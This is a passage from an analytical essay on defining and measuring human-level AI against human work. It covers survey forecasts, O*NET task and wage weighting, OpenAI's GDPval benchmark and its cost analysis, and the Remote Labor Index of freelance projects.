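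AI researchers have forecast very different dates for machines being able to do every task and for the full automation of all occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which researchers from the same pool answered one question or the other. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Slow adoption by employers can't easily explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about feasibility. Perhaps "every task" is abstract enough that respondents relied on a general impression of progress, whereas "every occupation" made them think of specific jobs that seem hard to automate, such as surgeon or priest.

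AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions. This makes the result depend less on the wording of either question. It also produces a date that neither group of respondents gave, so the original dates are worth reporting as well.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), used a more detailed definition in April and May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The professionals' performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so later improvements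 in human work don't raise the standard.

This milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence in several ways. A system could qualify even if it costs $300 an hour to replace an accountant who costs $60 an hour. It can also fail a tenth of the tasks in each job and be unable to do physical work. But the word "every" makes the milestone strict in another way, because a system that falls short in a single occupation doesn't qualify, however few people work in it.

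| Respondents | Milestone | Physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Apparently | Half expected it by 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | Yes | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

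The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The superforecasters' equivalent date is 2047. The median expert gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, and half of that is 40%, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, or about 60% overall, which puts the even-odds date between 2050 and 2065. These overall figures are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's account describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

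Wording doesn't explain all the differences between the surveys, since different people answered them in different years. But the two dates from the 2023 survey show that a forecast for one definition can't be used as a forecast for another, even when the definitions look equivalent.

### Judgement and hands

The best reason to leave out physical work is that failures at it are hard to interpret. A robot that drops a plate may have misjudged the weight, or it may have a poor gripper. We don't consider a paralysed lawyer less intelligent because they can't carry files. The computer scientist John Laird, whom Nilsson quotes, similarly recommended computer games for AI research because robotics involves problems of sensing and movement that are "far removed from the cognitive aspects of intelligence".

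Nilsson himself made some allowance for this. In 1996 he proposed a robot errand-runner that would work in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. It had to learn whatever tasks people could reasonably expect of it given its sensors and moving parts, so a robot without arms wouldn't have to lift boxes.

Leaving out a physical job also leaves out the thinking it requires. A home health aide has to notice that a patient is more confused than yesterday and decide whether to call a doctor. Even making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test inspired by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires working out where people keep things. A tester could keep this part of the work by letting the machine watch through a camera and tell a person what to do. That way, the machine wouldn't fail just because it couldn't handle objects.

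Some also suspect that the definition was narrowed to suit what machines can do. Perception and movement come easily to people but have been especially hard to automate, so a remote-only test removes much of the work that machines would do worst. Companies that sell software have a commercial interest in such a test. Nilsson refused this kind of concession when he told colleagues that humans do all of those jobs.

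The history makes the suspicion less convincing as an account of everyone's motives. Turing had already limited his test to text in 1950, long before any machine could hold a conversation. Ng designed his test to match the public's idea of AGI, which he described as computers that can do most or all knowledge work. He proposed it because he thought companies were setting a much lower bar, and wrote that it would be a good thing if every system failed. The restriction is also harmless as long as it stays in the name. "Human-level at remote work" is a clear claim that an employer can check, but a company that shortens it to "human-level" is also claiming that its system can do the work of dishwashers and roofers' helpers.

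## Occupational databases as lists of human work

Nilsson took his 22 job titles from a list of vacancies. Researchers who want a fuller list of human work usually start with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database. It supports career exploration, workforce development and economic planning, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). It was not designed to test machines, which explains many of its shortcomings as a test.

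### Occupations, tasks and ratings

Each occupation has a code, such as 43-3031.00 for bookkeeping clerks. The first six digits come from the government's standard classification of occupations, and the last two let the database divide an official occupation further.

Most occupation codes have a list of task statements, such as "Reconcile records of bank transactions". The current O*NET release has 18,838 statements, and according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each belongs to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations, an average of about 21 statements each.

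The ratings come from people who do the job and from experts on the occupation. The expert questionnaire for nannies, in the U.S. Department of Labor's *O*Net Data Collection, Individuals and Households* (2023), lists 19 tasks, including "Supervise and assist with homework". For each task, the expert marks whether it is relevant to the occupation and, if so, rates how often nannies do it and how important it is. The expert can add up to five missing tasks at the end. The questionnaire has no questions about how long a task takes or how much of a nanny's pay it accounts for.

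The answers produce three ratings. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who call the task relevant. Frequency has seven categories, which O*NET's *Task Categories* lists from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". Importance runs from 1 to 5, and the public website converts the average to a 0–100 scale using the formula (rating − 1) / 4 × 100, given in O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, so a 3 becomes 50. A task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3. All other tasks are "supplemental".

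Under these rules, a task can be rated very important and still be only supplemental. In O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, preparing payroll has an importance of 93, the second highest of 28 tasks, but it is supplemental, presumably because too few clerks do it. If the clerks' questionnaire works like the nannies', clerks who don't do payroll skip the importance question, so the 93 reflects only those who do. A researcher who weights tasks by importance alone will therefore give payroll too much weight. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided this by combining all three ratings when they decided which occupations were mainly digital.

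*Data Entry Keyers*, a careers page, lists storing completed documents as a core task of the occupation, but reading source documents and entering the data as supplemental. A test made only of core tasks would therefore omit data entry itself.

### The wage survey

O*NET's task ratings don't include pay, so researchers take wages from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a separate survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the bureau combines six rounds of data collected over three years from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. About two-thirds of them respond, and the bureau uses a statistical model to fill in data for the rest. The results give employment and pay for about 830 occupations, but not for individual tasks.

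The survey counts tips and commissions as pay, but not overtime or employers' spending on benefits. It also excludes the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, household workers and most of farming. It therefore has no wages for nannies whom families employ directly, although the other source lists their tasks. Law partners may be missing too, which would make the wage bill for lawyers too low.

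In May 2025, construction and extraction occupations had 6.4 million workers, or 4.1% of employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Their average pay was $65,360 a year, compared with $69,770 nationally. Their wage bill was therefore about $418 billion, or 3.8% of the national total of about $10.9 trillion. Weighting this group by employment or by wages thus gives nearly the same result. The calculation overstates the wage bill of occupations with many part-time workers, because the survey counts a half-time cleaner as one employee, while annual pay figures generally assume 2,080 hours of work a year.

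### From a wage bill to a task weight

To give each task a weight, a researcher can divide an occupation's wage bill among its tasks in proportion to their ratings:

weight of a task = (occupation's wage bill / national wage bill) × (task's rating / sum of ratings in the occupation)

Suppose 1 million bookkeeping clerks earn an average of $50,000, for a total wage bill of $50 billion. The employment and pay figures are invented, but the importance ratings are real and add up to 2,307 across the 28 tasks.

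| Task | Importance | Share of ratings | Assigned pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use accounting software | 94 | 4.07% | $2.04 billion |
| Prepare payroll | 93 | 4.03% | $2.02 billion |
| Comply with policies and regulations | 89 | 3.86% | $1.93 billion |
| Reconcile bank records | 85 | 3.68% | $1.84 billion |
| Maintain inventory records | 64 | 2.77% | $1.39 billion |
| The other 23 tasks | 1,882 | 81.58% | $40.79 billion |

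Using accounting software gets $2.04 billion of the $10.9 trillion national wage bill, so its weight is about 0.019%.

The formula assumes that employers pay the same amount for every rating point, about $21.7 million in this example. There is no evidence for this, since no employer pays by the rating point. Suppose clerks spend half their time in accounting software and two hours a month on inventory. Dividing pay by time would assign 50% of it to the software and about 1% to inventory, whereas the formula assigns 4.1% and 2.8%.

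Time would probably be a better basis because many employers pay by the hour, but the database doesn't record it, and frequency is a poor substitute. The Voorhees Center's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reproduces 2022 ratings in which two tasks tie at 89 for importance. Clerks operate calculators and other office machines hourly or more often, but receive and bank cash daily. In an eight-hour day, they do the first task at least eight times as often as the second. But if they do the first task eight times, for a minute each, and the second takes 40 minutes, they spend five times as long on the second.

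Even the choice of scale affects the weights. On the website's scale, accounting software has 47% more weight than inventory (94 against 64). On the original scale from 1 to 5, the same ratings are 4.76 and 3.56, a difference of only 34%. Either scale is fine for ranking tasks, but neither was meant for dividing up money.

### Splits and gaps

Splitting a task changes an equally weighted score, as it did with customer service in the invented economy, but the effect is small when the list is long. If a machine can do 14 of the 28 bookkeeping tasks, splitting one of those 14 into two statements raises its score from 50% to 51.7%. No single split of this kind can change a score on the 28-task list by more than 3.3 percentage points. Weighting tasks by importance doesn't solve the problem, because both halves may get a rating as high as the original.

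Weighting occupations by their wage bill limits the distortion to one occupation, because splitting a bookkeeping task statement in two shifts pay among bookkeeping tasks without taking any from plumbers. Overlapping statements cause a similar problem, and the bookkeeping list already has several about recording transactions on a computer.

Splitting a task does more harm when an occupation's weight depends on a count of tasks. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) studied 789,768 work-related conversations with ChatGPT. For each one, their software found the three closest O*NET tasks and dropped any that didn't match. It then divided the conversation among occupations in proportion to their number of matching tasks. A conversation that matches one bookkeeping task and one auditing task counts half towards each occupation.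 If someone splits the bookkeeping task in two and both halves match, bookkeeping gets two-thirds.

Tying each task to one occupation can also assign work to the wrong one. Somerstep and colleagues found more AI use in protective services, the group that includes police and guards, than Anthropic had found in its own study. They explained that this group's tasks include translation. As a result, they counted some chatbot translation requests as protective work.

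O*NET lists no tasks for some occupations. One earlier release had 1,016 occupation codes but task statements for only 923. Many of the others are catch-all categories with titles ending in "All Other", which cover jobs too varied to share a list. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored the database's tasks and matched them to the wage survey, but 89 of the survey's 861 occupations had no score.

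How much this matters depends on how much those occupations pay in total. Suppose they make up 5% of the national wage bill, and a machine outperforms people at 52% of the rest. Its share of the whole wage bill is then between 49.4% and 54.4%, so it's unclear whether the machine outperforms people at most work. If it outperformed people at 70% or 30% of the rest, the missing 5% wouldn't change the answer.

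### Old tasks and new work

The bookkeeping list still includes operating typewriters and comparing computer printouts with journals kept by hand. The database had four releases between December 2025 and August 2026, but only the last one updated task ratings, and only for 205 occupations. At that pace, updating the ratings for every occupation would take more than four years. O*NET (2026) lists 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but its yearly totals seem to count any kind of update, not just changes to tasks.

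Gan tested whether the age of the list matters. He used a language model to score how much each task consists of *execution* (producing something, such as drafting a report) as opposed to *evaluation* (judging whether something is right, such as auditing a report). He then compared occupation scores based on the task lists of November 2021 and May 2026. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, so the choice of release hardly affects this score. But the lists may have changed more slowly than the jobs themselves, and comparing two releases can't rule this out.

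O*NET eventually adds new work, but new tasks have no weight until they are listed. Its August 2026 release added or updated "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* describes an earlier search, using AI and human experts, that found drone-related tasks for 55 occupations.

This omission could be more serious than the typewriters, because it may make machines look more capable than they are. When software takes over some of a clerk's work, the clerk may spend more time checking the software. Suppose a machine can do 60% of the listed work, but the clerk now spends a quarter of their time on unlisted work that the machine can't do. The machine can then do 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, of the clerk's work.

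### Work that is hard to list

Some of the 28 bookkeeping statements aren't really tasks. "Comply with federal, state, and company policies, procedures, and regulations" describes how to do the other 27 and would be hard to test separately, but the formula assigns it $1.93 billion. By contrast, a single statement covers filing, answering telephones and handling routine correspondence.

Other work is missing because people rarely put it into words. A good clerk knows which customers pay late and which mistakes are worth mentioning to the manager. Work shared between occupations is also hard to fit into a list that ties every task to one occupation. Closing the month's accounts may depend on a clerk persuading a sales team to hand in its receipts, and that effort is easy to leave off the task lists for both occupations.

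*The O\*NET content model*, a review of the database, found that its questions and answer options were often vague or too complex. It also found gaps and duplication, though the ratings mostly had sensible correlations with wages. People can also read the same statement differently. In Gan's study, four people independently scored 200 tasks from 0 to 100 for execution, and two people's scores for the same task differed by 23.8 points on average. Averaging over an occupation's tasks should cancel out some of this disagreement, but that doesn't help a tester who designs a test from a single short statement.

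Somerstep and colleagues turned O*NET task statements into tests, arguing that using existing tasks removes the ambiguity of inventing new ones. One statement for human resources specialists is about scheduling or administering tests for employees. A language model combined it with a second statement to produce a request to find an employee called Sarah Chen, check her leave, write a Python quiz and book her exam. The occupation and the general activity come from the database, but the model made up nearly everything that determines how hard the request is to carry out.

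The same model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the tests, took them and simulated the software tools. Across almost 5,000 tests in nine occupations, it averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right overall steps, but made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. The task statements don't specify which of these results should count as doing the task.

### Abilities that every adult has

The database covers tasks and also rates the skills each occupation needs, such as programming and critical thinking. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that these skills are the wrong ones for judging AI systems, because they mostly distinguish one adult worker from another and leave out the abilities that nearly all adults share. An employer can assume that a person has those shared abilities, but not that an AI system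 does.

On a speaking scale from 0 to 100, lawyers need a level of 70 and paralegals 54. The lowest example on the scale, at 28, is greeting tourists and explaining the attractions. Starting there is reasonable if every applicant can already hold a conversation, notice that a listener is confused and remember what they said a minute ago. A machine might explain the attractions very well and still fail at one of these.

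Prunty and colleagues therefore replaced the skills with 18 basic capabilities in four groups: memory, executive control (such as planning and managing attention), understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative ability. They estimated the capabilities of six AI systems from their performance on test questions labelled by the demands each question makes. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was to their work. They found that different work activities rely on much the same core capabilities, so a weakness in one could affect a machine's performance in many occupations.

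They acknowledge that their method measures how well a system's strengths match the capabilities that matter most for a job, but not whether the system is good enough to do the job. A definition of general AI needs to cover both.

### How much the ratings matter

The choice between ratings sometimes makes almost no difference, which is reassuring given the many doubts about them. Gan's main method gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. He also tried equal weights, importance weights and frequency weights. Among white-collar occupations, the scores from all three correlated with the original scores at 0.98 to 0.99.

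The bookkeeping list helps explain why weighting tasks by importance makes so little difference. Its ratings run only from 64 to 94, so the weights are nearly equal. A machine that could do only the 14 highest-rated tasks would score 50% with equal weights and 52.8% with importance weights. Doubling the weight of core tasks can matter much more. A machine that could do only the 13 core tasks would score 46% with equal weights and 63% with double weight for core tasks. Gan's results agree so closely partly because execution scores don't follow the division between core tasks and the rest, though machine performance might.

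A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are equal. If every occupation scored five points higher under one set of weights than under another, the scores would correlate perfectly, but a machine could have 53% under the first and 48% under the second. The difference matters for a definition with a threshold at "most", though not for ranking occupations.

Gan compared different ways of weighting tasks within an occupation, but he didn't test whether a bookkeeper's work should count for more than a carer's, where weights based on wages and employment can differ a lot. He also had no data on time or pay for each task, and he cautions that his execution scores describe shares of task statements, not shares of time or spending. If clerks spend half their day on one of 28 tasks, equal, importance and frequency weights could all produce similar scores that are badly wrong.

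## GDPval: tasks chosen by total wages

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do economically valuable work. It chose occupations using O*NET and the government's wage survey, then paid experienced professionals to write tasks from their own work rather than using O*NET's one-line task statements. Other professionals compared a model's work on each task with a human's.

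### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the largest number of its workers. From each sector, they then chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to a limit of five. Retail has only four, so there are 44 occupations in total.

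| Sector | Share of GDP | Wage bill of chosen occupations | Largest of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | Property managers |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | Compliance officers |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | Production supervisors |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | Software developers |
| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | Registered nurses |
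| Finance | 7.4% | $407 billion | Financial managers |
| Retail | 6.3% | $583 billion | General managers |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | $259 billion | Sales representatives |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | Producers and directors |

The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Because the selection started with sectors, the list isn't simply the digital occupations with the highest total wages in the country. Real estate is the largest sector by value added, but much of that value is rent rather than pay, and its five occupations earn only a twelfth as much as the five in professional services. Concierges made the list with total wages of $1.8 billion, while an occupation in professional services needed more than $100 billion. Teachers are not on the list, presumably because education falls below the 5% threshold.

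Wages also don't affect how much an occupation counts once it is on the list. Every occupation has 30 tasks in the full set, so concierges count as much as general managers, whose total wages are 265 times larger. A score weighted by total wages could therefore be quite different.

To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each O*NET task as either manual or "digital/knowledge work". They weighted the tasks by the average of their three O*NET ratings, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of the weight was digital. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI describes this threshold as a starting point.

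Counter and rental clerks, who hire out things like cars and tools, narrowly qualified at 64%. GPT-4o labelled ten of their 16 tasks as digital, including advising customers on how to use and care for merchandise. It labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had labelled any one of the ten digital tasks as manual instead, the occupation would have fallen below 60% and been excluded.

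Some of this work is also only loosely "digital." Registered nurses score 81%, probably because the label covers any knowledge work, with or without a computer. The $3 trillion includes all of nurses' wages, but the test covers only part of their work. Reviewers checked that each task was mainly computer work, so a nurse's task might be to write a care plan but not to change a dressing.

### Writing and pricing the tasks

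The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about a tenth of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the task writer's finished work. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn a document of instructions and a set of screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations.

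Other people checked each task at least three times, and five times on average, to make sure that it was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could do it. OpenAI's models also flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. This probably makes the tasks more substantial than those in an ordinary working day, many of which take only five minutes. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

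Each task's dollar value is the hours it takes multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. A five-hour task in an occupation that pays $35 an hour has a value of $175, which is about the median for the public set. Values in the full set range from $8.53 to $32,029. These figures estimate the cost of labour, so they don't measure what the work is worth to a client.

The dollar values are probably too low even as estimates of cost, because they combine the median worker's wage with the hours of experts, who are likely to be faster than the median worker. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts would probably cost more. The headline score is unaffected because it doesn't use the dollar values.

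### Blind comparison

The graders work in the same occupation as the task writer. They see the request, the reference files and unlabelled pieces of work, and decide which piece is better or whether the pieces are equally good. For the first results, each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

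The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because a model's writing habits can give it away. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The human version also has an advantage, because the person who wrote the request produced it. OpenAI selected experienced professionals, so matching them is harder than matching the median worker.

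Graders often disagree. To measure this, the researchers scored each judgement 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost, and defined agreement as 1 minus the gap between two graders' scores. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%. Two graders who chose a winner by tossing coins would average 50%.

This much disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose there are no ties, one of the two pieces of work is always better, and each grader identifies it equally often. For two graders to agree 71% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons. In practice, some disagreement must reflect taste rather than error, since graders also consider style and layout.

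OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between human graders, but it agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers, and they still recommend human graders.

### Scores since 2025

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or tied on 38.8%. The original version of the paper described Claude's result as "just over half" of tasks, which the later version corrects to "just under half".

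Much of GPT-5's losing work was still usable. Other experts who reviewed work with which GPT-5 had lost rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that was catastrophic. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases and considered the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If those proportions hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 82% of its total output was usable. Nilsson's employment test requires only that machines can do a job acceptably, so by that standard GPT-5's result was about twice its official score. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such ratings for the professionals' work, some of which may also have been unusable.

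Scores rose quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.2 had beaten or tied with experts 70% of the time, according to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark*. In updated results that Patwardhan and colleagues presented on a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, the top model won or tied roughly 74% of the time. Human experts did the grading for both figures.

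These scores count ties as well as wins, which makes them hard to compare with the "outperform" in OpenAI's charter. A model could score 74% with 49% wins and 25% ties. It would win almost twice as often as it lost but outperform the professional on slightly less than half of the tasks.

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting Elo ratings instead of win rates against professionals. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of the test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The gap between two models' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. Under the usual chess formula, Sol would beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time, but Fable 5 would beat Sol only about 52% of the time.

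Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman associated with AGI, scored about 45 points below Sol in September. Astra still tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's broader intelligence index. It took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each one. Artificial Analysis did not say in its announcement whether people or a model graded the work.

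These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't measure whether a machine outperforms people. The gaps between models would be the same whether all of them were better or worse than the professionals. Ratings from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,890 points on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in June and 1,600 in OpenAI's table a month later.

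A score also depends on how testers set up the model. In the original study, GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points after testers prompted it to check its files carefully, gave it better tools, and added a step that picked the best of four attempts. Before these changes, more than half of its PDFs had stray black squares. Fixing a fault like this makes the work more valuable to a client without making the model much more intelligent.

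### Why a 39% win rate saves so little

GPT-5 completed the public tasks at about 1/474 of the cost of a professional. That comparison leaves out the cost of checking the work and redoing it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if necessary. The expected cost is:

C = M + R + (1 − w)H

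Here M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of having the expert review its work, H is the cost of having the expert do the task, and w is the probability that the model's work is good enough. On average, the expert costs $361 per task and the review costs $86. Running GPT-5 costs about $0.76, which is $361 divided by 474.

The researchers used 39% for w, which they define as the share of tasks on which the model's work is better than a professional's. But 39% is almost identical to GPT-5's reported rate of wins or ties, so w apparently includes ties. Including ties makes sense here, because a client can use work that is as good as a professional's.

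The expected cost with GPT-5 is therefore $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The cost gain is $361 / $307, or 1.18 times, a saving of about 15%. The table applies the same formula to GPT-4o and to two hypothetical models with GPT-5's running cost.

| Model | Good enough | Running cost | Review | Expected cost of redoing | Total | Cost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $86 | $316 | $402 | 0.90× |
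| GPT-5 | 39% | $0.76 | $86 | $220 | $307 | 1.18× |
| Hypothetical | 74% | $0.76 | $86 | $94 | $181 | 2.00× |
| Hypothetical | 100% | $0.76 | $86 | $0 | $87 | 4.16× |

GPT-4o costs more than it saves, even though running it is almost free. At GPT-5's price, a model's work has to be good enough at least 24% of the time to break even. If an expert still reviews everything, even a perfect model cuts the cost only by a factor of about four. Making the model cheaper to run would hardly help, since running it accounts for less than a dollar of the $307 cost.

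The expert could also keep asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough. GDPval estimates that this gives a gain of 1.63 times, but the calculation assumes that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded at 39% of tasks and always failed at the others, retrying would waste money. On the other hand, the expert can improve the request after seeing what went wrong, and later reviews may be quicker.

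Other assumptions push the estimate in both directions. The formula favours the model by ignoring the damage from catastrophic mistakes and assuming that the reviewer can always tell good work from bad. It disfavours the model by leaving out the review of the professional's work and assuming that the expert starts again whenever the model's version is worse than a professional's. If the expert accepted anything usable, w would rise to about 82% and the gain to about 2.4 times.

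### What the tasks leave out

GDPval excludes physical work, as well as tasks that involve communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each model gets one request with all the necessary information and delivers one result. Graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified.

In real jobs, working out what needs to be done can be a large part of the work. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval's tasks start after that decision, when someone has already asked for the brief and collected the documents.

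The researchers tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results. Professionals would probably also do worse with a vague request, but at work they could ask a colleague what it meant.

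The public tasks also involve only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. The paper's claim to cover most work activities refers to much broader categories, and the public set includes 26 of these 41 categories. A broad category such as analysing data can count as covered after a single task, even if an occupation involves many kinds of analysis.

Patwardhan and colleagues narrowed their description of GDPval in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper. The abstract had called it a benchmark of "real-world economically valuable tasks" and now specifies "digital knowledge-work tasks". The title still has the broader wording.

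### From a high score to "most" work

If a system won every comparison on GDPval, we could reasonably conclude that it can do well-specified computer tasks in these 44 occupations better than experienced professionals.

Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Workers in its 44 occupations earn $3 trillion, only about 27% of the national wage bill of $10.9 trillion. (The two figures are a year apart, so the share is approximate.) A system that did everything in those occupations better than people, including all of nursing, would still need to do well in many others to reach half of all wages.

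Success would probably carry over to some of those other occupations because they are similar to the ones tested. A system that does excellent work for accountants and financial analysts is likely to be useful to budget analysts too. But by Dingel and Neiman's estimate, all the jobs that can be done remotely account for less than half of US wages. GDPval also doesn't test the meetings, negotiations and follow-up questions that many of those jobs involve.

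An average can also hide large differences between fields. In the first results, the best models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale, while every model did badly in some other sectors. A model with 74% wins or ties overall could still lose nearly every comparison in several occupations, so the average would be of little use to employers in those fields.

Low scores are easier to interpret. If a system regularly produces worse work than a professional when given clear instructions and all the files, it is unlikely to do better when it has to find them itself. GDPval is therefore better for ruling out a claim that a system meets the charter's definition than for confirming one.

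Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against selecting fields by share of GDP or from O*NET when the goal is to track the most advanced models. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where expensive models are worth paying for. But because it omits large parts of the economy, it is even less suited than GDPval to testing a definition of general AI based on most economically valuable work.

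Some evidence suggests that GDPval scores help predict where businesses use AI. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reported that larger gains on the test went with faster growth in the use of the company's most advanced models. Across 19 kinds of business department, such as engineering and sales, GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval had a correlation of 0.34 with the growth in those models' share of use, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

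## Task suites priced by the market

GDPval estimates the dollar value of each task from hours and wages. A tester can instead use work that a client has already bought and value it at the price the client paid. OpenAI researchers did this in February 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software engineering jobs. A model's score was the total it would have earned in original fees from the jobs it completed. A high score was no evidence about other kinds of work.

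The Remote Labor Index extends the idea to a much wider range of projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released it in October 2025. Scale AI says freelance work shows most clearly what AI agents can do on their own, because each project has a clear brief, a price and a finished product.

### Collecting the projects

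Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and dropped 21 that didn't suit a standard test. They dropped local photography because it requires someone to be there, search-engine optimisation because it takes too long to show results, and back-end programming because their grading website couldn't easily display it. They also excluded work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management.

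They then advertised for freelancers in each remaining category. The 358 people they hired had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and sold the researchers 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. After checks, the final set had 240 projects in 23 categories. A few dozen of the projects came from other sources, mostly work the researchers had found online.

Each project consists of a brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The projects include work in architecture, product design, animation, audio production, video games and data analysis. In one project, a client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only the voiceover. Another client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. The median project took the freelancer 11.5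 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost $143,991.

These prices are better evidence of value than GDPval's estimates, because in most cases a client agreed to pay them. They are still rough, because the researchers relied on what freelancers reported, didn't adjust for inflation and commissioned a few projects themselves. The projects took more than 6,000 hours in total, so the average pay was at most about $24 an hour, compared with about $34 for American employees. A low price doesn't necessarily mean easy work, since freelancers in different countries charge very different rates.

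### Would a client accept it?

Three graders judge the machine's version of each project against the brief, the client's files and the professional's work, and the majority decides. The machine's version passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

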